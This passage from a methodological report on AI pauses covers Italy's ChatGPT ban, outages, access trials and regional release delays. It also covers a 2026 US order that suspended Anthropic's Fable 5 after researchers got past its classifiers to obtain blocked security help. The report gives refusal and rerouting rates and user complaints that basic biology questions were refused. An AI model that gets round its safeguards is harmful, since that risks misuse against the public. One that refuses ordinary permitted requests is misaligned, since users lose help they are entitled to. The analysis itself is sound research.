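Copilot was a more practical substitute for programmers. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers switched to it by comparing projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. The ban reduced activity by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. Switching would produce this pattern, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true losses could be equal. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that there was no substantial switching, but this test can't establish that.

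They also tried to exclude circumvention by limiting one analysis to the first week, assuming few people would have set up a VPN so soon. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests this assumption was wrong.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 office workers, people who get round a ban or never used the tool dilute its average effect. If the ban affects neither group, the loss to those who really lost access is:

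E = T ÷ [u × (1 − v)]

T is the average loss across everyone, u is the share who used ChatGPT before the ban, and v is the share of those users who bypassed the ban. Nobody has measured u or v for Italian programmers. The table shows what the estimated loss of 6.4% would mean under different assumptions.

| Share who used ChatGPT before the ban | Loss per user who lost access, if nobody got round the ban | Loss if half got round it |
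|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 64% |
| 40% | 16% | 32% |
| 60% | 11% | 21% |
| 80% | 8% | 16% |

The division also magnifies the statistical uncertainty. If 40% had used ChatGPT and half of them got round the ban, the confidence interval of 2% to 10% for the average becomes roughly 12% to 52% for those who lost access. If getting round the ban also reduced the evaders' output by 5%, the central estimate for those who lost access would fall from 32% to 27%.

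The formula can also test whether an estimate is plausible. Bonabi and colleagues cite field experiments at companies in which programmers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, so removing it would reduce output by about 21% (1 − 1/1.26). If losing ChatGPT had the same effect, a 6.4% average loss would mean that 31% of Italian GitHub users had relied on it and did not get around the ban, which is conceivable. The 15% loss among the newest users would require a share of 74%, which is hard to believe four months after ChatGPT's launch. Either ChatGPT mattered much more to beginners than Copilot did to company programmers, or the estimate for beginners is too high.

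Evasion of the ban shrinks its measured effect towards zero but does not reverse it. Different rates of evasion could therefore explain why one group of programmers had a smaller loss than another, but not why one study finds a gain where another finds a loss.

### Share prices and financial analysts

In a 2023 working paper, Bertomeu and colleagues studied the ban's effect on share prices by comparing listed Italian companies with firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe. They also scored companies' exposure to ChatGPT by how many of their workers' tasks it could do or assist with. During the ban, the shares of more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. Smaller and younger firms had larger losses. When they instead measured exposure by how often managers mentioned AI in calls with investors, the gap was 8.7%.

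This is too large to be the value of using ChatGPT for four weeks. If a company is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. The share prices also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged investors' confidence in these firms' long-term prospects, perhaps because they feared further regulation. If so, the 9% measures a change in expectations about future rules, and a pause with a known end date might not change those expectations.

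The figure is also a difference between two groups of companies, not a loss to the economy. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole. They suggest large listed companies may have gained some protection from smaller private rivals, but caution that they could not reliably estimate how the market would have performed without the ban.

In the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) focus instead on financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. Their abstract no longer includes the 9% figure. They report that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell shares also widened, which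 usually means investors are less sure what a company is worth.

Comparing analysts who cover the same company removes the effect of news about that company, so this design is stronger than a comparison between whole countries. It still requires that nothing else distracted analysts in Italy that month. Bertomeu and colleagues also checked the analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text, and found less AI use in Italy during the ban. Such software makes mistakes, but this is the only evidence in any of these studies that AI use fell. The drop in forecasts was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, which makes it more likely that the ban was the cause.

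### The missing estimate of privacy harm

These studies measure code, share prices and forecasts, so they can estimate losses from the ban. None measures whether it reduced harm to privacy, which was the authority's reason for acting. Measuring that would require data on leaks of personal information, children's use of ChatGPT, or people's success in keeping their data out of training.

The block itself probably did little for privacy. It kept four weeks of new Italian conversations out of OpenAI's systems, except those of people who got round it, but it could not remove personal data that OpenAI had already used in training. Any lasting benefit would have come from the age check and the right to object, and only to the extent that OpenAI would not have introduced them anyway.

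When OpenAI reopened the service in Italy, it also offered new rights to people elsewhere in Europe, so French users could have gained privacy protection because of the Italian order. A comparison between Italy and France would subtract that gain and could show no effect on privacy even if the ban had caused all the gains in both countries.

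## Outages, randomised access and phased roll-outs

Italy blocked ChatGPT only once, but AI services fail often. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, lists 5,868 separate incidents at 30 providers of AI and supporting services between January 2025 and October 2026. Providers don't plan these failures and users get no warning, so researchers treat them as small natural experiments. Other researchers have withheld AI from randomly chosen people or tasks, and one team studied a launch that reached Australia eleven weeks late.

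### Share trading while ChatGPT was down

When an outage affects every user, there is no unaffected group to compare them with, so researchers compare the outage with other days. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) studies 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with American stock market hours in 2023 and 2024 and lasted between 16 and 390 minutes. It compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

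ChatGPT failed at 12:41 New York time on 20 March 2023, ten days before Italy's order, and stayed down past the market's close at 16:00. The outage covered 40 five-minute trading intervals. The comparison uses the same intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, and excludes 15 March because ChatGPT also failed that day.

Matching by stock and clock time removes lasting differences between companies and the daily pattern of trading, but not differences between days. Silicon Valley Bank had failed on 10 March, so the comparison days fell in an unusually turbulent week, and 20 March might have been calmer even with ChatGPT running. That outage accounts for about 9% of the study's outage minutes. Over 21 outages such differences should partly cancel out, unless outages tend to fall on particular kinds of day. They might, because some happen when too many people use a service at once. Wu attributes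 19% of the model outages for which providers stated a cause to overload. If people ask ChatGPT more questions when there is big market news, outages would coincide with heavy trading and the comparison would understate the loss. Xiaoxue He could identify the causes of 11 of the 21 outages, and none of those was related to the stock market.

Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages and their number of trades by 6.3%. As a check, the study repeats the comparison as if each outage had happened a day earlier. Both measures were lower on those days too. These earlier falls were not statistically significant, but the fall in the number of trades narrowly missed significance at the 10% level, so the check gives the main result limited support.

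Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found lower trading volume across all investors during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Two articles from the team's university, Singapore Management University, give different figures for the fall. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6% of average volume, and Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, at roughly 10%. According to Chong, trading did not drop until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research and not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, as one would expect if investors used ChatGPT to digest it.

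Prices also moved less during outages, and researchers disagree about whether that is good. On one view, outages take away a benefit. Cheng and colleagues interpret the smaller price movements as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading, and they report that ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also provides evidence that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages.

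Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT gives millions of private investors similar answers, so they trade alike and overreact together. Volatility fell by 9% during outages, and the part common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. When ChatGPT was available, share prices tended to reverse a few days after private investors had sold heavily, which is typical of overreaction. The reversals were weaker after outages, though most of those estimates are only weakly significant. If this account is right, the outages briefly prevented a harm. A few hours of trading data can't show which account is right, because both predict calmer prices.

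Switching to other chatbots would shrink all these effects. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes separate research in which private investors' trades stopped following an AI-derived measure of sentiment during ChatGPT outages, so at least some investors did not switch. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Lee quotes Cheng as saying that big financial institutions now usually use several tools. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) have a better design for detecting switching. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they use outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separate severe failures of one provider from simultaneous failures of several. If a single failure has little effect but a joint failure has a large one, users were probably switching. They measure how share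 prices respond to news that arrives during an outage lasting past the market's close.

### Lost work and postponed work

When output drops during an outage, people may be postponing the work. Wu tested this with people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that anyone can read) that records the release of each new program and the trades of existing ones. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of people releasing a new program fell by 33% (confidence interval 8% to 51%). It was 18% below normal the next day, 34% below two days after the outage, and 23% above three days after. Over the four days together, it was 15% below normal (confidence interval almost zero to 31%), less than half the first day's drop.

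Programs already in operation kept trading at 99% of their usual rate. The same people released as many other programs as before, so a general lull on the blockchain is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the first-day drop is harder to believe. In a separate hourly analysis, Wu found that releases of new trading programs fell by 32% during OpenAI outages. If releases were spread evenly over the day, eight hours of outage would reduce the day's total by only about 11%. Either an outage holds up releases for many hours after it ends, or the daily estimate is too high.

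The average effect of brief outages is a poor basis for estimating the losses from a long pause. Multiplying the first day's loss by 28 to estimate the effect of a 28-day pause would overstate the loss by counting postponed work as lost, but would also understate it by leaving out projects that people can put off for a day but would abandon after a month.

### Access given, then removed

Outage studies rarely show who was using the AI, but experiments can, because the researchers decide who gets access. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, final version in the journal PNAS, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, across about fifty classrooms. One group practised with textbooks and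 notes. A second could also use a standard chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and a third had a version with instructions designed to protect learning.

Pupils using the standard interface did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and those using the protective version did 127% better. When the AI was no longer available, pupils who had used the standard interface did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

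The 17% is the effect of earlier access, not the immediate effect of withdrawal. Suppose a pupil who never had the tutor scores 60, one who has lost it scores 50, and one who can still use it would score 80. Bastani and colleagues compared the first two kinds of pupil, whereas the immediate effect of withdrawal is the fall from 80 to 50. A school deciding whether to allow the tool at all should also care about the ten-point loss in what pupils can do without it. Withdrawing a system may therefore leave people worse off than if they had never had it. The tests came soon after the practice, so they do not show whether pupils would catch up during a longer pause.

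Experienced workers may lose less when an AI system becomes unavailable. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, while many of the pupils had let the chatbot do the exercise. The effect of losing a system may depend as much on how people used it as on how long they had it.

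### Tasks without AI, and developers who refuse them

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, randomises tasks instead of people (METR 2026). Experienced programmers list tasks they intend to do on their own open-source projects, a random draw decides whether they may use AI for each task, and they record how long each one takes. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

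METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to speed up the work. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back certain tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI.

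Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average saving of 30%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the trial measures 10%. Randomisation makes the comparison among the submitted tasks fair, but those tasks do not represent the programmer's work. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, leaving them out makes working without AI look quicker than it is.

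METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the time saved. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence about the size of that increase. Other problems may bias the estimates, but in an unknown direction. Some developers found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while AI agents ran, and the quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the two conditions. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away for reasons unrelated to AI.

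Developers in METR's study could keep tasks out of the randomisation, which they could not do in a real pause. The tasks they held back are the ones a pause would slow most, so METR's figures probably understate the loss of speed. Some developers turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing rather than risk doing it without AI, which is also evidence of how much they value AI.

### Why trials of AI are hard to run

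Trials that compare people with and without AI are often called *uplift studies* because they measure how much AI raises performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. All but one were randomised trials.

The only problem that Paskov and colleagues class as specific to AI systems is that the product may change during the trial. A provider can update a model or its safety filters partway through, so that early and late participants use different systems. Keeping a fixed version solves this, but the version tested is soon out of date.

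Control groups are another difficulty, because AI is now part of ordinary software and people assigned to work without it may use it anyway. If AI raises output by 20%, and 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it, the measured difference will be only 20% × (0.9 − 0.3) = 12%. Participants also vary in how well they use AI, and their skill changes with practice. They know which group they are in, which can affect how hard they try.

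A trial with 55 people in each group will usually miss any difference smaller than about a third of the typical spread between participants. AI may therefore help considerably even if such a trial finds no effect.

Some of the experts recommended natural experiments and phased roll-outs as a partial remedy. Researchers can use these to study people in their normal setting, and can include far more people than in a laboratory trial, but they have to rely on the developer's choice of who goes first.

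### Eleven weeks late in Australia

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, and Australia on 15 December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* and used difference-in-differences, with Australia as the comparison country. They left out the 26 weeks before the October launch, when the company was testing the tool on some users in the other three countries.

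Access lengthened the median petition by an estimated 54 words, from a baseline of 110. Vocabulary became more varied, the reading level rose by about one and a half school grades, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters judged petitions written after the launch to be better written and more persuasive. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. Since about 35% of petitions ever got a comment, this interval rules out all but a small improvement, but it doesn't establish that results got worse. The share reaching ten signatures did not improve.

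By waiting for the tool, Australians lost a good deal in the quality of their petitions' text but little or nothing in the support those petitions attracted. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI may have improved the wording but not the substance, that readers may have distrusted text that sounded like AI, or that writers who had put in less effort may have done less to promote their petitions. They could not test which explanation was right.

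They also report worse results for repeat writers, but these are poor evidence that gaining access reduced support. Among people who gained access between their two petitions, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second. The odds fell even more, by 34%, among people who had access for both.

As in Italy, the main comparison depends on one country. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, early in the eleven weeks, which may have changed how people there used petitions. Corpus and colleagues found consistent results using a synthetic control that also drew on New Zealand and India, so Australian events are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Australians could use ChatGPT throughout, so the study estimates what the built-in tool added to the chatbots people already had. A pause covering every such system could have a larger effect.

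### How closely these designs resemble a pause

| Evidence | Length | Warning | Who went without | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outages and share trading | 16 minutes to 6.5 hours | None | All ChatGPT users | Other chatbots |
| AI outages and trading programs | 1 to 24 hours | None | Customers of the failed service | Other providers' models |
| School experiment | Test after each practice session | Yes, at least after the first session | Pupils in the trial | None during the test |
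| METR's trials | One task at a time | Yes, before each task | One developer, on random tasks | Ordinary tools, and AI on other tasks |
| Change.org | Eleven weeks | Australians had no access to lose | Petition writers in one country | ChatGPT and similar tools |
| Diary study | Four working days | Yes, with an end date | Ten volunteers | Search engines and colleagues |

The diary study has no comparison group, so it can't estimate an effect, but it describes how people cope. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without language models. Participants took longer over tasks, accepted rougher writing and disliked having to ask other people for help. Some understood their work better and felt it was more their own. One participant put off tasks until the study ended, which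 suggests that a pause with a known end date will produce more postponement than an open-ended one. Another said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, which is the same kind of selection problem that METR faces.

The effects of losing AI can depend on how many people lose it, even when the restriction lasts the same length of time. Participants in the diary study felt at a disadvantage because everyone around them still had AI. During a national ban, colleagues and competitors lose it too, and employers may relax their deadlines. Trials that deny AI to a few people could therefore overstate the strain on each person. They also miss losses that spread between people, such as when a delay in one team's work holds up another's.

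Each study design provides evidence about a different kind of restriction. Outages resemble the first hours of a sudden withdrawal, and the school experiment resembles a withdrawal from people who have come to depend on a system. METR's trials are closer to an employer's rule against using AI for certain tasks. The Change.org roll-out is the best model for a delayed launch because Australians had never had the tool, although it was the company that staggered the launch, and not for safety reasons.

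### Lost use and averted harm

Most of these studies measure what people did less of or did more slowly. The exceptions measure harms from ordinary use, such as herding among investors or weaker learning. Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish school experiment, has since worked on a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a Turkish school chain. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, he attributes the harm described in the 2026 draft to teachers letting AI produce their materials with very little input of their own. Findings like these can justify restricting AI use in schools, but they aren't evidence about fraud, leaks of personal data or attacks.

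Uplift trials of misuse come closer to measuring the harm that a pause would avert. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed tested, at least in part, whether AI could help an attacker cause severe harm. Three of the 16 will probably remain unpublished because of commercial or security concerns. Even a published result measures only how much access helps one person, so estimating the harm averted also requires figures for the chance of an attack and for leakage among attackers.

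## Models withdrawn or delayed by governments and regulation

Governments can order developers to withdraw AI models, and their rules can lead developers to launch late in some countries or not at all. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide for up to 19 days, and one researcher has since compared programmers who lost access with others who had never used the withdrawn model. The best evidence on late launches is a record of 375 releases, with a probable reason for each delay but without an estimate of how many delays would have happened anyway.

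### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had more safeguards, including classifiers that block or reroute risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the afternoon of 12 June the company received an order under the government's export-control powers to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

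The order formally restricted use of the models, but it led Anthropic to withdraw them. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, researchers could have used those users as a comparison group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider controls that establish users' nationality, so a future order might leave such a group.

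The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to help with security work that its classifiers normally block. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, which stayed on sale, could do the same work. If so, the suspension prevented little misuse of this kind, because attackers could switch models. Leakage among attackers would then be close to 100%, rather than the 20% used in the break-even calculation for a delay.

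Anthropic was defending its own product, however. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the government published neither the order nor a specific finding of danger. Officials may have feared that someone would find a broader way round the safeguards. Nobody had done so by the time access returned, but Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. No published figures show whether attacks fell during the suspension.

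By the end of the suspension, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The order probably made this fix more urgent, but Anthropic may not have needed a suspension to make it, since it rewrote its biology filter later that summer while Fable 5 stayed in service.

### Programmers who lost Fable 5

Only one published study of the suspension seems to have a comparison group. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) identifies users from public GitHub records, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add the model's name to work it helps with. It compares 297 affected developers, who used Fable 5 in its first three days, with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still on general sale, and showed no sign of using Fable 5. The outcome is the share of pull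 requests merged, meaning accepted into a project, within seven days.

Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The figure averages the gap between the suspension and the three days before it with the gap between the suspension and the two weeks after it. Using both gaps helps rule out unrelated events, because such an event could produce the same pattern only if it affected Fable 5 users alone, began around 12 June and ended around 1 July.

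The two gaps do not look like effects of the model, though. Hua reports them separately only after scaling them by how much developers used Fable 5. The table's figures of about +0.7 and +2.2 points come from undoing that scaling.

| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | Merge rate compared with the suspension, after subtracting the comparison group's change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June, before release | None | −2.6 points |
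| 9 to 12 June, available | 82% | About +0.7 points |
| 15 to 30 June, suspended | 1% | 0 (baseline) |
| 2 to 15 July, restored | 27% | About +2.2 points |

Developers used Fable 5 three times as much in the first three days as after the return. If the model had caused the gains, the gap should have been about three times larger in those first days, but it was smaller. The merge rate also differed by 2.6 points between two periods when nobody had Fable 5, more than the estimated effect. All these figures are imprecise, and none differs significantly from zero.

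The outcome also leaves little room for an effect, because the affected developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week before the release. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied with the work. This measure would probably miss any time Fable 5 saved or any harder problems it solved.

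Developers opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so they don't seem to have slowed down. But Hua had no reliable comparison group for this count. The main estimate also gives most weight to the busiest developers. When Hua included all pull requests and weighted each developer equally, the gain from access was 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). This was the only statistically significant result among the many checks on the suspension estimate.

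The study is better evidence on switching. During the suspension, 75% of the affected developers' pull requests that credited Claude named Opus 4.8. Hua therefore measured the effect of losing the best model while a close substitute from the same company was still available, a much milder restriction than Italy's block on all of ChatGPT. The records cannot be used to measure how much work moved to rival companies, because only about 7% of these developers' pull requests during the suspension credited Claude, and the rest do not show which tool, if any, the developer used.

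### Products built on a withdrawn model

A programmer can choose another model from a menu, but a company that has built a product on one model has to change its code. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how developers made this change when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models on a published schedule. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. In 94% of cases the model's name was written into the program, so requests would fail until someone edited it. People who checked a sample of the late changes classed only 40% as repairs to a live product.

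Longer notice appears to reduce late changes by developers. They made 89% of their changes late when Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots. The Assistants API may be a special case, because leaving it meant rewriting code, which encourages planning. Across 13 retirements, longer notice was also associated with a smaller share of late changes, but the link narrowly missed statistical significance.

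The June order gave customers no notice. Of the late changes that Kim studied, 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month, so a 19-day suspension could end before most affected products had adapted. Few products can have depended on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. Suspending an established model would probably break many more products.

Only 8% of the developers who named a replacement moved to another provider, so rivals gain little from an ordinary retirement in which the original provider offers a successor. They could gain much more from an order that removed all of one company's models.

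### Refusals and rerouting

Users did not always get Fable 5 even while it was available. When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's own apps passed it to Opus 4.8, while software connected directly to the model received a refusal unless its developer had turned on rerouting. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compiles the rates at which independent testers saw this happen before the suspension. Anthropic's own early figure comes second-hand from the website Tech Jack Solutions.

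| Source of the figure | What it covers | Refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary user sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general benchmark | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates are compatible because each covers a different mix of requests, and a biologist would have had very different access from a novelist. Test results also depended on how testers scored refusals. In Vals AI's testing on a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

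There are no matching rates for the period after the return. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but not by how much. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, some users complained within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic says a further update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its own tests. Without the starting rate, we cannot tell whether rerouting fell, for example, from 10% of requests to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%. Running the same benchmark before and after the suspension would therefore compare two filter settings and reveal little about the harm of being without the model.

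### Why the return has no single cause

The low use of Fable 5 after 1 July has several possible explanations, because Anthropic changed more than access.

- **Filters.** The new classifier sent more routine coding work to Opus 4.8.
- **Price.** Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, a date that Anthropic later moved to 12 July. After that they had to buy credits.
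- **Data retention.** Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to detect misuse. The suspension moved users to models without this condition, and returning meant accepting it again.
- **Alternatives.** Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, and the US holiday on 4 July fell in the first week.

The withdrawal on 12 June is a cleaner natural experiment, because access ended suddenly and for a reason unrelated to users' work. But the three days before it are a poor baseline, since people were trying out a new product and Anthropic was still adjusting the safeguards. On 11 June it announced that users would now see when a filter for requests about building advanced AI had acted (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this filter affected about 0.03% of traffic (reported in Fortune, 2026), so the change is unlikely to have mattered to most users.

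Anthropic could have separated the causes by randomizing when accounts regained access, with some returning on 1 July and others two weeks later. Comparing these groups would measure the effect of access. Among the accounts that returned first, Anthropic could have randomized three terms independently: whether Fable 5 was part of the subscription or cost extra, whether the account got the stricter or looser of two filters that officials had approved, and whether Anthropic kept its data for 30 days or a shorter time. This would create eight versions of the product, but each comparison would use all the accounts that returned first. For example, half of them would pay extra and half would not, with the other terms balanced between the halves.

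Hua calculates that detecting a three-point change in the merge rate takes 650 to 1,500 developers when each is compared with their own earlier work. Comparing the change between two randomised groups takes 2,600 to 6,000 in total. The same accounts could be used for all three comparisons, as long as the effect of one term does not depend heavily on another. Anthropic would also have to record attempted misuse, or the trial would measure only the benefits lost.

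Outside researchers can't assign accounts, but they can use changes that affected only some customers. The July price change applied to subscribers and not to businesses that pay per request. The August filter update mainly affected people who ask about biology. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained Fable 5 slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers. Each difference could support a difference-in-differences estimate of one cause's effect, although the delay in regaining Fable 5 was probably too short to reveal much.

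### How stop orders are designed and lifted

Perez asks of any power to stop an AI system what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority, what evidence justifies the decision and whose knowledge counts. In June 2026, Anthropic could switch off its models within hours but could not do so for foreigners alone. The government used its export control authority because the United States has no law specifying who may halt an AI system. The evidence was one reported bypass, and Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had described it only verbally.

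Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

Perez describes the two models as returning in stages that depended on evidence. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day. But Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to future models, rapid reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough, or whether the government would accept the same terms from another company.

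In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the wider release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Perez says the request relied on voluntary agreements, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the resulting preview period government-mandated. Outsiders can't check how long the preview period lasted, as with Anthropic's training delay.

The rules for lifting an order also affect what anyone can learn from it. If officials wait until the reported problem has gone, the weeks after the model returns will look safer than the weeks before the order, even if the withdrawal achieved nothing. Publishing the test for lifting the order would at least let outsiders check what had improved. If approved organisations regained access in two groups chosen by lottery, the group still waiting would provide the missing counterfactual.

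### Late releases in the EU and the UK

Regulation can delay a model even when no government orders a delay. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of these arrived late or not at all in the EU, and 7% did in the UK. GovAI counts 68 such cases. This is close to the sum of the two groups, about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 probably include many models twice, once for each market.

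GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 cases. It tentatively names regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of them. Most of these 56 involve data protection law, especially how it applies to training on personal data. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the record and were not yet enforceable. The work has not been formally peer reviewed.

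Press coverage dropped some of this caution. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, quotes one of the authors, John Lidiard, as saying that European regulation "led" companies to delay or withhold models. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, treats the cause as settled in the headline. (The GDPR is the EU's main data protection law.)

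When researchers attribute a late release to regulation, they are judging why it was late, not estimating whether it would have been late without the regulation. Suppose they attribute 33 of 40 late EU releases to data protection law. If 10 of those 33 would have been late anyway, because the company also lacked computing power or support for European languages, the law caused only 23 of the delays. This is hard to judge from public sources, which depend heavily on what companies choose to say, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation.

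Attribution can also understate the effect. If a developer postpones a launch everywhere while it resolves a European legal question, the release dates match and no delay is recorded. The same problem affects withdrawals. Europeans and Americans both lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, so a measure that uses the United States as its baseline would record no gap.

The UK is a useful comparison because it has broadly the same data protection law as the EU. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate of delays is probably due to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. Language is another possible reason, since a model that works well in English is ready for the UK before it is ready for most of the EU. If so, regulators did not cause all of the four-point difference.

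The percentages also do not measure what users lost, because they give a minor update the same weight as a leading model and a short delay the same weight as a permanent absence. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. The EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though software developers there could use the model from the first day. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, a much higher rate than for the four companies together, so the average is a poor guide to what any one company will do.

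Researchers could better estimate the effect of regulation by studying dated decisions by regulators. In June 2024, for example, Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta responded by postponing its AI assistant in Europe. A study could compare the gap between European and American launch dates before and after the request, separately for products that train on Europeans' data and products that do not. If the gap widened only for products that train on Europeans' data, regulation would be a much more convincing explanation than language or computing power. But other companies probably also took the request as a warning, so they would make a poor control group.

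## Restrictions on single functions and uses, and whether harm fell

A use restriction usually targets one specific harm, so it should be easier to check whether that harm fell than after a ban as broad as Italy's, but researchers have rarely checked. The best-documented case is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In January 2026 the share of sexualised pictures among the images Grok posted publicly fell by more than 80%, but nobody has separated the effect of the restrictions from that of public pressure or fading interest.

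| Restriction | Harm it targeted | Evidence on that harm | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
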